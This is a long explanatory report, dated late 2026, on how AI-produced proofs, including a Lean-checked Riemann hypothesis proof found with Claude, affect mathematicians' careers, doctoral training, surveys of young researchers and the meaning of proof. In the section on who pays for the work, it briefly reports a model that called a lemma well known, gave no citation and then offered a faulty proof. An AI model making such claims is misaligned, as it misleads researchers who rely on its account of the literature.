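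The claim about speed and cost became much easier to believe in September. After the Navier-Stokes announcement, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that he did not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". He called human mathematicians "dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". In October 2026, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

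OpenAI's October results cost very roughly $1,100 to $11,000 each, including failed attempts, which were common because its model made progress on only about 9% of the problems. In a survey that autumn, one young researcher imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor and a postdoc at $40,000 a year. The comparison is a little unfair to the postdoc, who also learns, teaches and talks to colleagues, and no university could buy the model OpenAI used in October. Still, the price gap is large enough that it would remain even after substantial adjustments.

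Two days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, Ken Ono told about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley, that they might be graduating into "a profession that might not even exist" and needed to brace. Ono had left academia for Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes an angry audience that interrupted every slide with questions, and one person was not sure what the takeaway was supposed to be.

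The premise about employers is the weakest. Universities do not use up theorems or sell them, and they can all use any published theorem for free, as they could when all the authors were human. They hire people who prove theorems because these people's reputations attract students, grants and other good researchers, and because somebody has to teach the courses. A cheap supply of theorems from a company provides none of these benefits.

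Research funders, by contrast, pay for new mathematics. An agency with $40,000 to spend can reasonably ask whether a postdoc or computing would produce more of it. The argument therefore threatens grant-funded temporary posts more than it threatens professors with heavy teaching loads.

### Bessis on theorems as a currency

David Bessis predicted much of this in the spring, before AI had solved any famous problem, in an essay subtitled "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it". He thinks both could happen at once because mathematicians are rewarded for something other than what they produce.

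Bessis, like William Thurston, thinks mathematicians produce understanding, but the profession rewards them for theorems. This worked for a very long time, because people could seldom solve a hard problem without first inventing new concepts. Bessis compares a solved conjecture to a cryptographic proof, because it was evidence, very hard to fake, that the solver had had a new idea.

He uses his own career as an example. He considers his best work to be two definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. His reputation comes from another paper, which used one of these definitions to settle a well-known conjecture about groups of symmetries. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions, which was fair enough because they were the same person.

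AI can solve a problem by noticing that somebody published the missing idea long ago in another field. Bessis calls the stock of such unnoticed connections "the Overhang" and expects it to be gigantic, because a mathematician typically reads a few hundred papers in a career and there are millions. The mathematician who noticed a connection used to get the reward, and usually added new concepts and questions along the way. A model trained on the whole literature can find the connection first without adding any concepts or questions. The unit-distance and quasi-Riemann proofs both came after his essay and fit his description well, since experts found that each combined known ideas in new ways.

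AI can also produce correct proofs that nobody learns from. Early in 2026, Math Inc published a 200,000-line Lean formalisation of the theorems about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions that had won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal. Volunteers had been formalising the same theorems for several years, and wanted their version to be general enough for others to reuse. Math Inc got the recognition for finishing first, and anyone who cleaned up its code could expect little credit. Patrick Massot, an expert on formalisation, said that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to work on less glamorous projects.

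If this happened across mathematics, machines would prove the theorems that used to earn people jobs, and nobody would be employed to understand them. The profession could then collapse even though AI had not taken over the work that mattered. Bessis expects students to leave and funding to run out, and mathematics to recover later in a different form. He wants mathematicians to explain publicly that their product is understanding, and to start rewarding it, before a spectacular AI proof makes the explanation sound like an excuse.

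A mathematics professor who commented on the essay was less worried. The professor said that most of the public has never known what mathematicians do and probably assumes, correctly, that they are paid to teach. Researchers at elite universities might therefore have more to fear than an ordinary "teacher-scholar". This is a good objection to the prediction that funding will disappear, because Bessis describes how mathematicians choose each other, but other people decide how many posts there are.

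Rewarding understanding is also hard to do fairly. Bessis himself credits the old system with limiting arbitrariness and nepotism, because anyone competent can check whether a candidate has proved a theorem. Judging how well somebody understands a subject leaves more room for favouritism. Harvard CMSA suggests asking applicants for communication statements or explanatory videos, and crediting independent work even when an AI result overlaps with it. It also wants committees to stop placing the highest value on the first proof of a result when AI could easily have found the argument. Etingof and Gerovitch would rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations. Talking to candidates is probably the better test, because AI can easily write a communication statement for them, but it takes much longer than counting papers and may favour confident speakers.

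Some mathematicians will work to understand an AI proof even when they can't be credited with proving the result first. After OpenAI published its non-sofic group in August, Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom quickly wrote a paper that simplified the result and built on it. Established researchers are freer to do this than someone who has to apply for a job next year.

### What AI companies want from mathematics

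Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, wrote in Boston Review in June about why companies spend so much money on a subject with so few customers. In his view, they see mathematics as the purest form of reasoning, and therefore as a necessary step towards a general intelligence they can sell, but have little interest in the subject itself. He quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a future in which people buy intelligence "from us on a meter", as they buy electricity. Solving a famous problem also gets a company attention, which helps it attract investment.

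Harris tests this on the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had yet proved. He rejects some people's claim that a proof might matter for encryption, because computers had already confirmed the hypothesis far more accurately than anyone has confirmed the physics behind today's technology. For commercial purposes, he argues, this is as good as a proof, so a company that spends heavily on a proof must want something other than to know that the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians want to know why the primes behave as they do, and an explanation counts as mathematics only if others are free to share it, an arrangement Harris calls a gift economy.

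Harris contrasts it with an email his department received in January from the firm Handshake AI. The firm offered senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read and summarise scientific papers. Harris considers this alienated labour, the Marxist term for work whose product belongs to somebody else. The results would belong to Handshake's client, which the researchers would presumably never be able to name.

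Others describe the companies' motives similarly but with less hostility. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told The Washington Post, in *This may be the first academic profession*, that some AI companies focus on mathematics because it is a proxy for almost any activity that takes a lot of intelligence. He suspected that mathematicians were "the canaries in the coal mine".

Harris does not predict that mathematicians will become redundant. He thinks they can still choose how to use AI, and points to small projects that avoid the commercial products, including one that needed only a hundred lines of machine-learning code and a laptop. But if he is right, companies probably can't be relied on to replace public money. A company that funds mathematics for prestige has no reason to keep paying once the famous problems run out or investors stop being impressed. If universities had cut their research posts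 by then, they could not restore them quickly, because training a mathematician takes most of a decade.

But the companies' proofs can be valuable to others whatever the motives behind them, and number theorists got a great deal out of the quasi-Riemann proof that OpenAI paid for. Some people at these companies also clearly care about mathematics. In early August OpenAI invited about 40 mathematicians to its offices to discuss the future of the profession. Daniel Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics", about a world where AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts. He thought this was unlikely but that mathematicians had to act to prevent it.

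Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described other futures to The Washington Post. Mathematics might become like software engineering, with hundreds of people working on one problem, or like physics, with AI models serving as the particle accelerators. It might also become like curating a museum, with people choosing among AI's discoveries. Mathematicians would have work in all three, but curating would presumably employ the fewest.

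### The case that the work will change

Terence Tao accepts most of what the pessimists say about proving theorems. In his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". In an interview earlier in the year, he had said that within a decade AI would do many of the things that take up most of mathematicians' time, but that these would turn out not to be the most important part of the job.

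*Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, summarises his more recent version of the idea. Mathematicians have always worked under "proof scarcity", and they built their journals, prizes and doctoral programmes to reward people who could supply proofs. Mathematics is now moving into "proof abundance", and mathematicians could then spend their time digesting and explaining results, exploring the mathematics around a theorem, building shared libraries of formal proofs and working together in much larger groups.

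James Maynard, the Oxford number theorist who improved on Yitang Zhang's theorem about prime pairs, was more cheerful at the Royal Society. He called the quasi-Riemann theorem the most important result in analytic number theory for a hundred years and expected AI to "usher in a golden age of mathematical discovery". He may well be right, but such an age could still have very few jobs for mathematicians. Astronomers, for example, have more data than ever, but nobody now employs people to draw what they see through telescopes.

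András Juhász, writing for Proofs and Prompts, argues that mathematicians' fear for their jobs should not decide how people do research. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but refuse, on the grounds that what really matters is the understanding they gain from running experiments. He also imagines a coachman who objects to the first cars because the real purpose of travel is to enjoy the scenery. His view is that if unsolved mathematical problems matter to the public, nobody should hold up the solutions, and if they don't, it is unclear why the public pays for work on them.

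The cancer comparison works best for mathematics with applications. A patient benefits from a drug without knowing how it works, but few people outside mathematics benefit from knowing that a conjecture in group theory is true. Much of the benefit comes from people who understand the proof and use it. Juhász partly allows for this, since he means proofs that people can read and study. The coachman had reason to worry about his job, even though he was wrong about travel. Juhász makes a strong case against reserving problems for humans, but it does not ease the fear of redundancy.

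*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an August essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, defends mathematicians by arguing that they can do things AI cannot. It sorts AI's successes into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. None of them had required an extensive new theory. The essay concludes that AI was "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", but warns that this might not last long.

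Several of these judgements aged quickly. Tao publicly estimated in October that people and AI together would prove the Riemann hypothesis in around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The proof came a month later, with a Lean file of about 17 million lines, the length given by Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

| Claim | Date | What happened |
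|---|---|---|
| Bessis imagined a company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, but did not expect exactly this. | Spring | Overtaken in November, by a proof more than eight times as long. |
| AI is nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians (Schneier's website). | August | Overtaken for proving, by Navier-Stokes in September and the quasi-Riemann theorem in October. |
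| AI has not built a substantial new theory (Schneier's website). | August | Experts found no new concepts in the quasi-Riemann proof. Nobody has read enough of the Riemann proof to say. |
| The Riemann hypothesis will fall in around 2050 (Tao). | October | Overtaken in November. |

All the failed forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve, so it is risky to defend mathematicians' jobs by listing what AI cannot do yet. Juhász himself expects that AI may soon be good at building theories too. Tao's position is safer because it depends on what people want from mathematics. Melanie Matchett Wood made a similar argument in *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching* (Tang and Zhao, 2026), for which student reporters interviewed a dozen Harvard mathematicians. She said that AI should increase human understanding and that people should not let their knowledge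 "only be stored in machines". If society wants people who understand mathematics, it will need mathematicians however good AI becomes. Whether it wants enough of them to fill today's departments is a political question that nobody has yet put to taxpayers.

### The evidence on jobs

Official statistics could hardly show an effect of the AI proofs by December 2026. Universities usually approve academic posts months before they advertise them, and most American posts on offer this autumn will start in autumn 2027. American departments made their offers to this year's new doctoral students by mid-April, five weeks before OpenAI announced the unit-distance result. Current applicants are the first to have seen the Navier-Stokes and Riemann proofs.

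Harris writes that the United States lost 200 mathematics PhDs this year because of cuts to graduate programmes. Given their timing, the cuts cannot have had much to do with the AI proofs. He adds that the combined stock-market value of the companies and start-ups doing AI mathematics would pay for 200 PhDs a year for 500 years.

Separating the two causes next year will require figures for applications and places as well as the total number of students. If departments offer fewer places while applications hold steady, the likely cause is money, but if applications fall while places hold steady, students are changing their minds. Comparing mathematics with subjects that faced the same cuts but where AI has achieved less would also help, because a cut to all of science should affect both. Even this comparison would be imperfect, since a funder might use AI as an excuse for a cut it wanted anyway,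 as one respondent to the autumn survey expected.

Ono and Levent Alpöge are among several well-known mathematicians who have taken jobs at AI companies. Jacob Tsimerman announced at the July ceremony where he received the Fields Medal that he was going to OpenAI to work on AI safety. Bessis reports that many younger people are making similar moves and says he would probably do the same in their place, although he doubts that the companies can hire very many. These few famous cases don't show how often mathematicians are leaving, and some of these people left for the opportunity rather than out of fear for their old jobs.

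The best evidence so far is the survey of young researchers run by three doctoral students at MIT between 17 September and 8 October. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs.

| Question | Pessimistic answer | Optimistic answer |
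|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to stay in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months ago? | 70% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Will AI make it harder or easier to get a tenure-track job? | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Has AI made you more or less motivated to do research? | 77% less | 10% more |
| Do you enjoy using AI for research? (people who use it) | 55% no | 31% yes |

Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, read most of these figures off the survey's charts and took them as a sign of a dying field. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8%, about twenty people, had decided to.

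The survey has serious limits, which Brandenberger and colleagues acknowledge. They distributed it through departmental email lists, group chats and word of mouth, and people upset about AI probably had more reason to respond. The question about staying in academia asked only about the direction of change, so someone whose chances had dropped from 80% to 75% counted the same as someone who had given up. The survey also opened nine days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, when emotions were strong. But nearly all the responses came in before OpenAI's October release, and all came in before the Riemann proof, so a survey today might well find more pessimism.

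The survey measures what people feared in September, and many of them may be wrong about the job market. But fear can shrink a profession even without job cuts, if students leave it, starting with those who have the best alternatives. One respondent found it equally plausible that AI would reduce demand for mathematicians and that it would increase demand because more of them would be needed to keep up with AI.

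### Who pays for each part of the work

Proving is the part of mathematicians' work that AI has changed most. Among the survey respondents who described how they use AI, 54% used it to prove specific results and 13% had used it for complete proofs. AI still fails in ordinary ways. When one of these respondents tried it on a small lemma, it replied that the lemma was well known, failed to produce a citation and then gave a faulty proof. University salaries and research grants pay for human proofs. AI companies have paid for the biggest machine proofs, while 62% of the respondents with an AI subscription paid for at least part of the subscription themselves.

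People still chose the questions in nearly all the famous cases of 2026. OpenAI's October results, for instance, answered questions that mathematicians had posed. No one is paid separately for asking good questions, and committees have given little credit for it, though Harvard CMSA now wants them to. This may not remain human work. One respondent spends less time on details thanks to AI and more on formulating problems, but expects AI to overtake them at this too within a year or so.

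Ball expects human skill to be most in demand for exposition. A speaker at the Royal Society compared OpenAI's October papers to the undigested notebooks of a genius. Wood said in August that even the best models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and rush through the hard ones. The models seem to do better when a reader can ask questions. One respondent now understands papers much faster because they no longer have to wait for a meeting with their adviser to clear up a difficulty.

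Very little money is available for exposition. Textbooks bring in modest royalties, and OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops. Handshake's $400 an hour was for teaching a model to summarise papers, so the best-paid work in exposition may be helping to automate it. A respondent suggested that AI companies should hire people to edit their proofs, since "that creates jobs and then someone actually reads it". This would be cheap by the companies' standards, and it could reduce mathematicians' complaints about them.

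Among the respondents who described their use of AI, 68% had it look for mistakes. Universities don't save on salaries when Lean or a language model does part of the checking, because referees already do it unpaid. A greater danger than job losses is that people will spend their time on the checking that remains. One young researcher had received AI proofs to check from several professors and found it insulting to go from collaborator to "machine checker".

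Teaching funds most mathematicians' jobs, and AI could do more damage to those jobs by disrupting teaching than by proving theorems. Ashvin Swaminathan, a Harvard postdoc whom Bessis quotes, reports that far fewer students come to office hours or ask for tutoring, and that they do extremely well on homework but much worse in exams. If students or universities decided that mathematics courses were no longer worth paying for, departments would shrink even if their members could still prove things that AI could not. However, the professor who commented on Bessis's essay thought that the falling demand for college places had much more to do with the shrinking number of young people than with AI.

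In applied work, a client or employer usually pays for an answer. Bessis thinks it would be entirely rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations that govern fusion reactors, even if nobody understood the solution for another century. By this reasoning, AI could replace an applied mathematician's calculations more easily than a pure mathematician's explanations. But somebody still has to turn an engineering problem into equations and judge whether the answer fits the real machine. One respondent in applied mathematics was "quite comfortable" betting that AI would not take this over. Another, whose research is mostly writing code, works dozens of times faster with AI but gets more code than they can review. Brune and van Erven insist that a human must remain responsible for understanding a result and standing behind it, and an employer who accepts this has to keep at least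 one person who can do so.

### Doctoral students

A doctoral student needs a problem that is new but not too hard. Bessis points out that good supervisors choose problems with an accessible strategy, often ones that only require connecting existing ideas. AI is especially good at these problems.

AI can now often supply the theorem for a thesis, but the student still has to learn. One respondent wrote a first paper because an older student needed help with simple but tedious calculations. AI could easily do these today, but the work gave the respondent a project and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The respondent urged supervisors to keep giving students such problems.

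This is sensible advice, and the usual rules allow it, because a thesis has to be new but need not be something a machine could not do. Students run into difficulty when they try to publish. One respondent wrote that it was no longer possible to publish partial results, because somebody might quickly solve the whole problem with AI. Another avoids AI to learn, and sees students who use it publish more. A third has a supervisor who expects heavy use of AI, which leaves less time for learning things slowly.

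Students report different effects of AI on their abilities. One uses it to skip the struggle of reading difficult arguments, feels that this is "making me stupider", and finds the temptation harder to resist each time. Another rarely gets stuck any more because AI always has suggestions. But this student has missed obvious ideas that AI did not suggest, and wrote that it is hard to keep looking for a sixth idea when you already have five.

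The survey also adds to the evidence from September that mathematicians have begun to keep quiet about their research. One research group told a visiting graduate student about its unfinished work, and the student then privately sent the group's head an AI proof of one of the problems. Other mathematicians have stopped sharing work in progress or listing open problems at the end of their papers. The accounts are few and anonymous, but they come from ordinary researchers who are not working on million-dollar problems.

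Money makes the competition less equal. According to DeepTech, about 17% of the respondents pay $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, or $2,400 a year from a student's or postdoc's income. One respondent feared that if hiring criteria stayed the same, the job market would become a "class struggle" between people who could and could not afford the best models. Departments could fix part of this fairly cheaply by paying for access, and 23% of respondents with a subscription already had one through their department or university.

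Harvard CMSA wants universities and funders to put students and young researchers first, and to keep room for contributions that do not depend on AI. It also suggests that departments could, for now, accept research statements without future plans. Applicants would then not have to predict what work will be left to do, or publish a list of problems that others could give to a chatbot.

American departments also need doctoral students as teachers, so they may keep admitting them even if their job prospects get worse. This would maintain the number of places but train more people for jobs that do not exist, which people were complaining about long before AI. A student who started this autumn will finish between 2029 and 2032. Supervisors cannot know what hiring committees will want by then, but they can tell the student now whether the department will accept a thesis that the student understands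 well but whose main theorem AI could have proved in an afternoon.

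## November 2026: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has read in full

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. He and Tristan Buckmaster published their Navier-Stokes proof the same day. The Riemann proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern how many primes fall into sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code rather than a paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives the archive's size as 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines.

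### What Alpöge released

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the timeline in the note runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published its quasi-Riemann proof, to 16 November. Most of OpenAI's October results took a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude through a series of attempts. He credits Claude with the decisive idea, and McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

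Alpöge gave the length of the argument as his reason for not publishing a paper. He wrote that a prose version he had drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages and that it would have been inappropriate to post it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted on X three days later that this number was a "joke". The true length was about 60,000 pages, which would still take more than sixteen years to read at ten pages a day. Many articles had already repeated the larger figure.

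The code is no easier to read, because it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments. An independent audit of the archive, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), lists some of the names, such as "slot_mv_extension_with_origin_geo_cl".

Anthropic had gone public the day before the announcement, which made some people suspect a publicity stunt. Alpöge wrote in the note that this cynical interpretation was false.

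### The argument in outline

Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented in the 1960s for a related problem, in which finite number systems replace the whole numbers. In that setting, the Riemann hypothesis amounts to showing that an equation does not have too many solutions. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity m at every solution. (For example, x³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 0.) A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting each as many times as its multiplicity, so the equation has at most D/m solutions.

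Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for the ordinary whole numbers. Claude's idea was to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns a highly symmetric function on one group into a highly symmetric function on another. The chain has about √x links for a sum over the primes up to x, so it would have about a thousand for primes up to a million.

Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician who has mapped the code, divides the proof into fourteen components in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). They combine into three steps:

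1. The chains of theta lifts, together with a great deal of other number theory, give a ceiling for certain combinations of sums over primes. Such a combination stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as you like, for every x in a window from Y to Y^(3/2). There are windows like this with Y as large as you like.
2. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would add a wave that grows faster than the ceiling. Waves rise as well as fall, so in a late enough window the sum would break through. There is therefore no such zero.
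3. By symmetry, there are none on the other side of the line either.

The last two steps use methods that analytic number theorists know well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the ceiling. After a very early look, Tao thought that the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the proof drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

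### How volunteers checked it in a day

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the statement it is supposed to prove? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step?

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through these questions and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The statement was the easiest part to check, because Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, had contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis for some time and experts had examined it carefully. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in the library, and several checkers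 written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

Anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the verification. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) reports a run at the University of Waterloo that covered all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) records that one independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A few of the slowest runs were still going on 22 November, but no checker rejected any part of the proof.

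On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a different proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, an expert, had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Nobody could vouch for Masullo's proof after months of expert reading, whereas Alpöge's was certain within a day, although nobody had read it.

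### What mathematicians can use at once

As Pagel points out, mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these theorems now hold without that condition, and nobody needs to understand the new proof to use them. In October the quasi-Riemann theorem had already removed the assumption from many of them, but often with weaker numerical bounds.

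For example, Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log log n. The number 5,040 itself breaks this rule, because its divisors add up to 19,344 and the limit is 19,237. The number 10,080 satisfies it, with a sum of 39,312 and a limit of about 39,877. Until November nobody knew whether some enormous number would break the rule. Volunteers have since joined Alpöge's code to an existing formalisation of Robin's theorem, so Lean has checked this consequence too.

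Dirichlet L-functions matter for the famous theorem that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, for example 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. In 1997 four mathematicians proved it in a short paper that assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Harald Helfgott announced a proof without the assumption in 2013, but it grew to more than 500 pages, and people were unsure of it until a formal check that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026. Ten days after that check, the 1997 proof no longer needed its assumption.

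The Riemann hypothesis is not quite enough to show that there is always a prime between two consecutive squares. It implies that the gap after a prime p is at most a constant times √p × log p, but consecutive squares near p are only about 2√p apart.

Other theorems depend on more than Alpöge proved. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest possible period for 7. Christopher Hooley showed in 1967 that infinitely many primes have the longest possible period, but he assumed the Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions than Dirichlet's. The theorem of 20 November does not by itself remove that assumption.

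Hardly any mathematicians had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so many cared more about the method than about the answer. Fermat's Last Theorem is the obvious precedent. It has almost no consequences, but number theorists have used the techniques in Andrew Wiles's proof ever since. The new code probably contains connections and techniques of this kind, and Pagel calls getting at them "the extraction problem". Number theorists can already cite the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem, but they have to find out what the techniques are before they can adapt them.

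### Older proofs that people could not fully check

Mathematicians have accepted proofs beyond anybody's power to check before, though in each case they knew the plan.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They listed nearly 2,000 small arrangements of countries and showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then confirmed that you could shrink each arrangement, colour the smaller map with four colours and extend the colouring to the original map, so no such smallest map could exist.

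A student can follow this plan in an afternoon. Doubts about the program that checked the cases lasted until 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a version in which the small kernel of a proof checker verified every step. Formalisation gave people more reason to trust the theorem, but the thousands of cases were no more enlightening than before.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had the same problem on a larger scale. It had about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation, and its referees stopped at 99% certainty. The journal printed it in 2005 with a caveat. Hales could explain how his argument worked, and the formal version later provided the certainty that refereeing could not.

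The classification of finite simple groups is different because people wrote the proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, as primes are of whole numbers, and the proof that the list is complete takes up about 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by roughly a hundred authors. No one refereed the whole proof. Specialists announced in 1983 that they had finished, but one large case remained open until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in 2004 with more than another 1,200 pages. Mathematicians used the theorem anyway, trusting colleagues who each understood part of the proof.

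In the autumn of 2026 AI agents at the company Axiom Math formalised the classification in 24 days. According to Quanta Magazine, they found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers that experts had relied on for decades. Either side can cite this as evidence. None of the errors invalidated the theorem, presumably because the people who made them had the right ideas. But nobody could have known that all the errors were minor until every line had been checked, and the gap of 1983 was serious.

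In all three cases, people understood the strategy years before a machine check removed the remaining doubt. For the Riemann hypothesis, a machine checked the proof before anyone understood its strategy, so nobody could explain, as Hales could, roughly why the theorem ought to be true.

### Does a proof have to make sense to people?

The American mathematician Ronald Graham told Scientific American in 1993 that it would be very discouraging if a computer one day confirmed the Riemann hypothesis with a proof nobody could understand. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think something like this has now happened. In September, after the Navier-Stokes announcement, they had discussed in *After Math* (2026) whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Their later essay is about what a proof is.

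De Toffoli and Duede start from the idea that proof is special because anyone who has a proof can, in principle, check it alone. Without it, you have to trust the colleague who tells you that the theorem is true. They argue that proofs could free people from relying on such trust because people could grasp them and pass them on.

Mathematicians' proofs have gaps, and the usual reason given for trusting them anyway is that somebody could, in principle, turn any of them into a formal proof. This made the formal proof look like the ideal that ordinary proofs only approximate. AI has now produced many formal proofs that nobody understands, and De Toffoli and Duede think this should make mathematicians reconsider the ideal. They want a proof to be shareable and intelligible, and to give people insight. The editors who published their essay call this a "radical new definition".

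The essay's title puts "proof" in quotation marks and calls the result "an empty triumph", as if the Riemann hypothesis were still open. But De Toffoli and Duede accept that a formal proof is deductively valid and that a machine can check it without anyone understanding it. They are also right that formal proofs do not prevent every error, because the formal statement can be wrong. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, however, and experts examined it long before Claude proved it. The essay's argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

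Their point about testimony is stronger. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of Lean is trusting software, hardware and the people who wrote the definitions. You can rerun the check, but that is more like repeating an experiment than following an argument, and it teaches you nothing new about primes. But most mathematicians have never read the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem either, and believe it on the word of people who have. The main difference in November was that nobody had read the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians had no one to ask about it.

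Under the stricter definition, the Riemann hypothesis would have remained unproved after 21 November, although no sensible person would bet against it and everyone could use its consequences. It would become proved once enough specialists understood the argument, without becoming any more certain. Somebody would have to decide how many specialists are enough. No single person has ever fully understood the classification of finite simple groups, yet few people would say it lacks a proof.

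A proof written by a human is not guaranteed to be correct either. Shinichi Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture, a famous statement about sums of whole numbers, passed peer review and appeared in a journal in 2021, but most number theorists still do not accept them. In 2018, two experts had reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair.

It seems simpler to use "proof" as before and say that mathematicians also want an explanation. On this reading, De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians did not get what they most wanted in November. But "empty" is too strong a word for a result that made a century of conditional theorems unconditional.

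William Thurston had drawn much the same distinction in 1994, in a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted journals to label speculative work clearly so that readers would not confuse it with rigorous proof. Thurston answered that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that one existed, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. The reaction to the Riemann proof fits this description almost exactly.

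He also held that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and only secondarily because they check formal arguments. This claim has held up less well. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had gone further and argued that confidence in a theorem comes from a social process of reading, teaching and using it, which formal verification could never replace. Fukui replies that they were right that acceptance is social but wrong about which parts of it would remain so. The kernel is enough to check the proof, but people still have to decide beforehand what the formal statement should be and work out afterwards why it is true.

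Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, learned this from his own failure. A journal rejected his solution to a well-known problem about magic squares, and the referee suggested formalising the proof. When he tried, Lean required him to state separately a claim he had glossed over in his manuscript, and he saw that he had no proof of it.

A stronger reply to Thurston comes from the history of algebraic geometry. Between the 1880s and the 1930s, an Italian school produced deep theorems using geometric intuition, and its members felt that they understood their subject. Later mathematicians found that the foundations were unsound and some of the claims false, and had to rebuild the field. People can feel that they understand something when they are wrong, and others who share their intuition may not notice. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, accordingly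 values mathematics above all for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, doubts that people can benefit from mathematics without understanding it. He argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn 2026) that they cannot simply order the answers they need from mathematicians, because they would not know what to ask for. This is convincing for an engineer with a vague problem, but it applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, which has been a precise question since 1859. It does apply to later research, because number theorists who do not know how the proof works can only guess which further problems its method might solve.

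### Getting the ideas out of the code

A formal proof that no one understands is at least unusually well suited to study. It contains every step, and a reader can use a computer to find exactly which earlier results a given lemma depends on.

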